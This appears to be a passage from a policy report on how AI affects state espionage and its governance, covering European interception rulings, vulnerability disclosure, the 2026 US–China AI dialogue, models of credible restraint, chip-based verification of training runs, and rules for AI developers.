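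In October 2022, President Biden extended some privacy protection to foreigners by ordering that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate regardless of a person's nationality. The order also created a way for people in approved countries to complain. But it listed understanding foreign governments' intentions as a legitimate purpose of collection, so it did little to limit diplomatic spying.

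### European rulings on bulk interception

In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on bulk interception in Britain and Sweden, allowing the practice but requiring safeguards throughout. An independent body must authorise the interception, the agency must assess at each stage whether it is necessary and proportionate, and an independent supervisor must review it. Britain had broken these rules because a minister approved the warrants and the applications did not describe the kinds of search terms the agency would use. By then a newer British law required judges to approve such warrants.

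The court divided interception into stages: collecting messages, searching them automatically, examination by an analyst, and keeping or sharing the material. It thought the intrusion on privacy increased at each stage. AI makes the boundary between searching and examination less clear. If a model summarises every message before an analyst sees any, an agency could call this an automatic search, although the model has done much of what an analyst used to do. How strictly courts treat such summaries will affect how far European agencies can use AI under these rulings.

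Foreigners can benefit from the safeguards. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights let an American in Florida and an Italian in Berlin complain about British interception, because the interception took place in Britain. But a foreign ministry cannot bring a complaint as a victim. The court's rulings bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which do not include the United States, China or Russia. The members' governments supervise compliance through a joint committee.

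### Espionage in international law

No treaty bans espionage in peacetime, and states that punish foreign spies also send their own abroad. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations comes closest to a ban, because it makes an embassy's official correspondence inviolable. Almost every state has joined it, but agencies still read diplomatic messages. The Crypto AG operation, for example, continued for decades after the convention came into force.

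Timor-Leste has challenged spying more successfully than most victims. It accused Australia of bugging its government offices in 2004, during negotiations over undersea gas, and began arbitration to cancel the resulting treaty. Australian intelligence officers then seized documents from the Canberra office of Timor-Leste's lawyer. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its legal advisers, including those about future talks on the sea boundary. A new treaty in 2018 gave Timor-Leste at least 70 per cent of the revenue from the main disputed gas field, up from half under the old one. The spying allegation was only one reason for the change, but it helped Timor-Leste reopen the earlier deal. A state that expects its spying to lead to a deal being reopened may gain less from reading a rival's messages, which weakens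 premise 3. However, the victim first has to find out about the spying, and Timor-Leste learned of the bugging from a former Australian intelligence officer.

States have occasionally agreed to limit how they use stolen information. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack computers to steal trade secrets for their own companies. The promise did not cover spying on each other's governments.

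### Disclosing or keeping a software flaw

Access through hacking depends partly on what governments do with the software flaws they find. Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, published in 2017, a board of officials from several departments decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret for spying. The board weighs how many people use the software, how useful the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. Its members include departments that want safer software, but the NSA runs the secretariat, and agreements with foreign partners or private suppliers can prevent disclosure. The government reports to Congress each year. It disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the first public figures, which did not include how many it kept secret.

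Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, until someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool online. In May 2017 North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals in Britain.

AI changes the odds that someone else will find the same flaw. Researchers at RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has an 84 per cent chance of staying secret for three years. If rivals with good models found half of the remaining flaws every year, the chance would drop to 12.5 per cent, and the United States would have more reason to disclose them. A large American lead in AI would have the opposite effect, because the NSA could expect its flaws to stay secret for longer. The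 process is therefore likely to give foreign governments less protection the further they fall behind in AI.

The board also does not decide what private companies publish. For example, it was up to OpenAI and Anthropic to report the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft has warned that this could help the Chinese government stockpile them.

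### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the leading powers could give rivals more time to respond, which would weaken premise 4. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two countries' texts differ. The American text describes a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and promises another exchange *by* November, while the Chinese text describes a dialogue on AI and promises the exchange *in* November.

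Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more vaguely that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). Trump then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Both sides promised more cooperation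 on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). It is unclear whether officials held the exchange promised for November as a separate meeting.

If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has said how the other could verify compliance. The understanding would also let intelligence agencies use AI to read and select intercepts, as long as a person approved any resulting attack.

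The incident channel may be more useful. If China found a malicious program in its nuclear command network, it could ask whether an American model had entered the network by accident before assuming that an attack was coming. The United States could reassure China, but China would have little reason to believe it if the NSA had planted the program.

### How a leader could show restraint

Promises made in talks are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government planning to dominate its rivals would make the same ones. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They aim to make a preventive war against the United States less likely. They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, not that it is the best one.

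A promise of restraint by the country leading in AI has to remain convincing even after that country becomes so powerful that today's punishments no longer matter to it. The promise also has to hold if new leaders take over, or if the country's leaders change their minds when they discover how much power they have.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to compare possible signals. State A expects to gain a decisive advantage, and state B does not know whether A is restrained or aggressive. Suppose dominance is worth 100 units to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and each side would lose 30 units in a preventive war.

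A could first try to prove its good intentions by giving up 20 units. A restrained A would do this to avoid losing 30 in a war. But an aggressive A would do it too, because it expects to gain 100 later and would still end up 80 ahead. A restrained A would give up at most 30 and an aggressive A as much as 130, so B learns nothing from any amount that a restrained A is willing to give up. Losses that A bears later, whatever it does, have the same weakness.

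A penalty that applies only if A breaks its promise can make the promise credible. An aggressive A still gains 60 by breaking its word if the penalty is 40, but gains nothing if it is 100 or more. B still cannot tell which kind of state it faces, but either kind would then keep the promise. A penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they benefit, and a state that dominates the world has less need of a good reputation.

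A can reassure B more easily if B doubts that A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B would lose 100 units if A trampled it and 30 in a war. B then attacks if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30 per cent. If B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage, A has to convince B that the chance of A using it is below 30 per cent. If B instead sees a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then get it, A only has to convince B that the chance of A using it is below about 54 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is much more feasible under realistic uncertainty than in the worst case.

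Several of the proposed safeguards need no new technology. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could appoint people with a record of restraint, limit access to versions of a model without these protections, and tell more members of Congress about secret weapons developed with AI. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but the law would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a brief attack by machines.

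These measures can backfire. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons invented by AI, its rivals might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

More speculative mechanisms would create larger penalties or remove the option of attacking altogether:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise.
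- **Active shields.** Weapons would work only in response to an attack, or only within an agreed area.
- **Automatic degradation.** Evidence of an American first strike would trigger a mechanism that disabled important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres.

Each could fail if the United States grew strong enough. It might take back its chips by force, spoof the sensors on its own weapons, or build new systems without the restrictions. Escrow also conflicts with current American policy, because in November Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres abroad.

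The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a precedent for automatic penalties. If a participant reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but against a weaker country, which is much easier than punishing the strongest one.

Even a fully convincing promise of this kind would do little to limit spying, because a state can read its rivals' messages for decades without threatening their survival. A model trained to respect sovereignty might refuse to help break into a foreign ministry, but an agency that had its weights could cheaply train it to stop refusing.

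### Verification through chips and data centres

Rivals would want to check such promises, which would mean confirming that the leader's declared models lack dangerous abilities or tendencies and that it has no undeclared models. Patell and Guest consider both very difficult with current technology. Most verification proposals start with AI chips, because few companies make them and large data centres are hard to hide.

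The factories could record each chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random and ask the owners to show them the chips. They could also send a chip a coded message that only that chip can reply to correctly, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the sender.

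Inspectors could check what the chips have done by using a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips would regularly record a short fingerprint of the model, a number computed from its weights that does not reveal them. The developer would keep the full records. Inspectors could pick one stretch of training, repeat it on a computer both sides trust and see whether the result matched the next recorded fingerprint. Repeating one stretch in a thousand would take about 0.1 per cent of the original computing.

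These methods are much better suited to catching a secret training run than the secret reading of messages. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and diverts 20,000 of them to train an undeclared model. Inspectors who ask to see 150 chips at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. An agency that wants to read a billion messages a day, each 100 tokens long, would need only about 230 chips if each could process 5,000 tokens a second. The inspectors would have to ask for about 13,000 chips to have the same chance of finding one of those missing.

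The registry would also start with gaps, because inspectors cannot ask for the serial numbers of smuggled chips that nobody has recorded. Chips could eventually enforce some agreed limits themselves, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology will take several more years to develop.

Countries have often verified agreements by intercepting each other's signals, a practice that the argument about communications treats as a danger. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union intercepted the radio signals that missiles sent back during tests. Their 1991 START treaty banned encrypting most of these signals so each side could keep listening. States that want to check a rival's promises about AI may likewise depend on intercepted messages, which would give them a reason to resist limits on interception.

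### Rules for the companies that hold the models

Testing, audits and transparency rules could make it harder for a company or government to keep a powerful model to itself. Two American directives of June 2026 deal with access before release. The first, an executive order, tells national security agencies to develop secret tests for models capable of advanced hacking, ExecutiveGov reports. Developers may voluntarily give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. The second directive tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most capable models to their staff quickly and to avoid depending on one supplier. It promotes the use of AI in intelligence work and, as ExecutiveGov describes it, sets no limit on reading foreign messages.

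Early testing could widen the gap between the United States and other countries by up to a month if it let the NSA use a model before anyone else. The NSA tests models for hacking skills, which are also useful in its own work. However, testing a model for dangers is different from using it on intercepts, and the NSA's deputy director did not say whether any company had joined the scheme.

The White House later told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. The government can test these models after publication, but by then it can't ask the developer to delay or change them. The exclusion keeps the government from slowing the release of models that foreign agencies can run themselves, but it also means missing some dangers.

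On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press and NDTV Profit described it as voluntary, and it has no legal force. Gizmodo reported in October that Trump had chosen Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton already oversees the American intelligence agencies, so he may not be independent enough to limit how they use AI.

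State laws are legally binding, but they regulate AI companies and cannot control which foreign messages the NSA reads. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and explain how they use outside assessors. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models internally. These summaries could reveal some dangers of models that only a company's own staff can use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

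The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, order changes and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers also cover American and Chinese companies that sell models in the EU. But the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells a translation system to a hospital and a version for intercepted communications to a spy agency, the Act covers only the hospital's system. The exemption leaves this part of intelligence work to national governments, and it applies to foreign agencies that spy on Europe as well as to Europe's own.

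### The United Nations and China's proposed body

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual global dialogue, which is due to meet for the first time in Geneva in July 2026. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The panel summarises evidence but cannot impose rules on anyone or inspect them, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could still help countries with few experts judge how far behind they are and what they need to defend, which would partly counter premises 4 and 5.

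In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. At a September 2026 meeting of leaders of developing countries in India, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", according to Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power*. He also renewed a proposal for a global agreement on AI governance but did not explain how it would work. If the organization helped its members obtain models, chips and training, it could weaken premise 5 more than a panel of experts would.

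Members of a shared AI project could also become dependent on its host. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A ministry that used a shared AI service run by a Chinese company would therefore risk giving China access to its documents.
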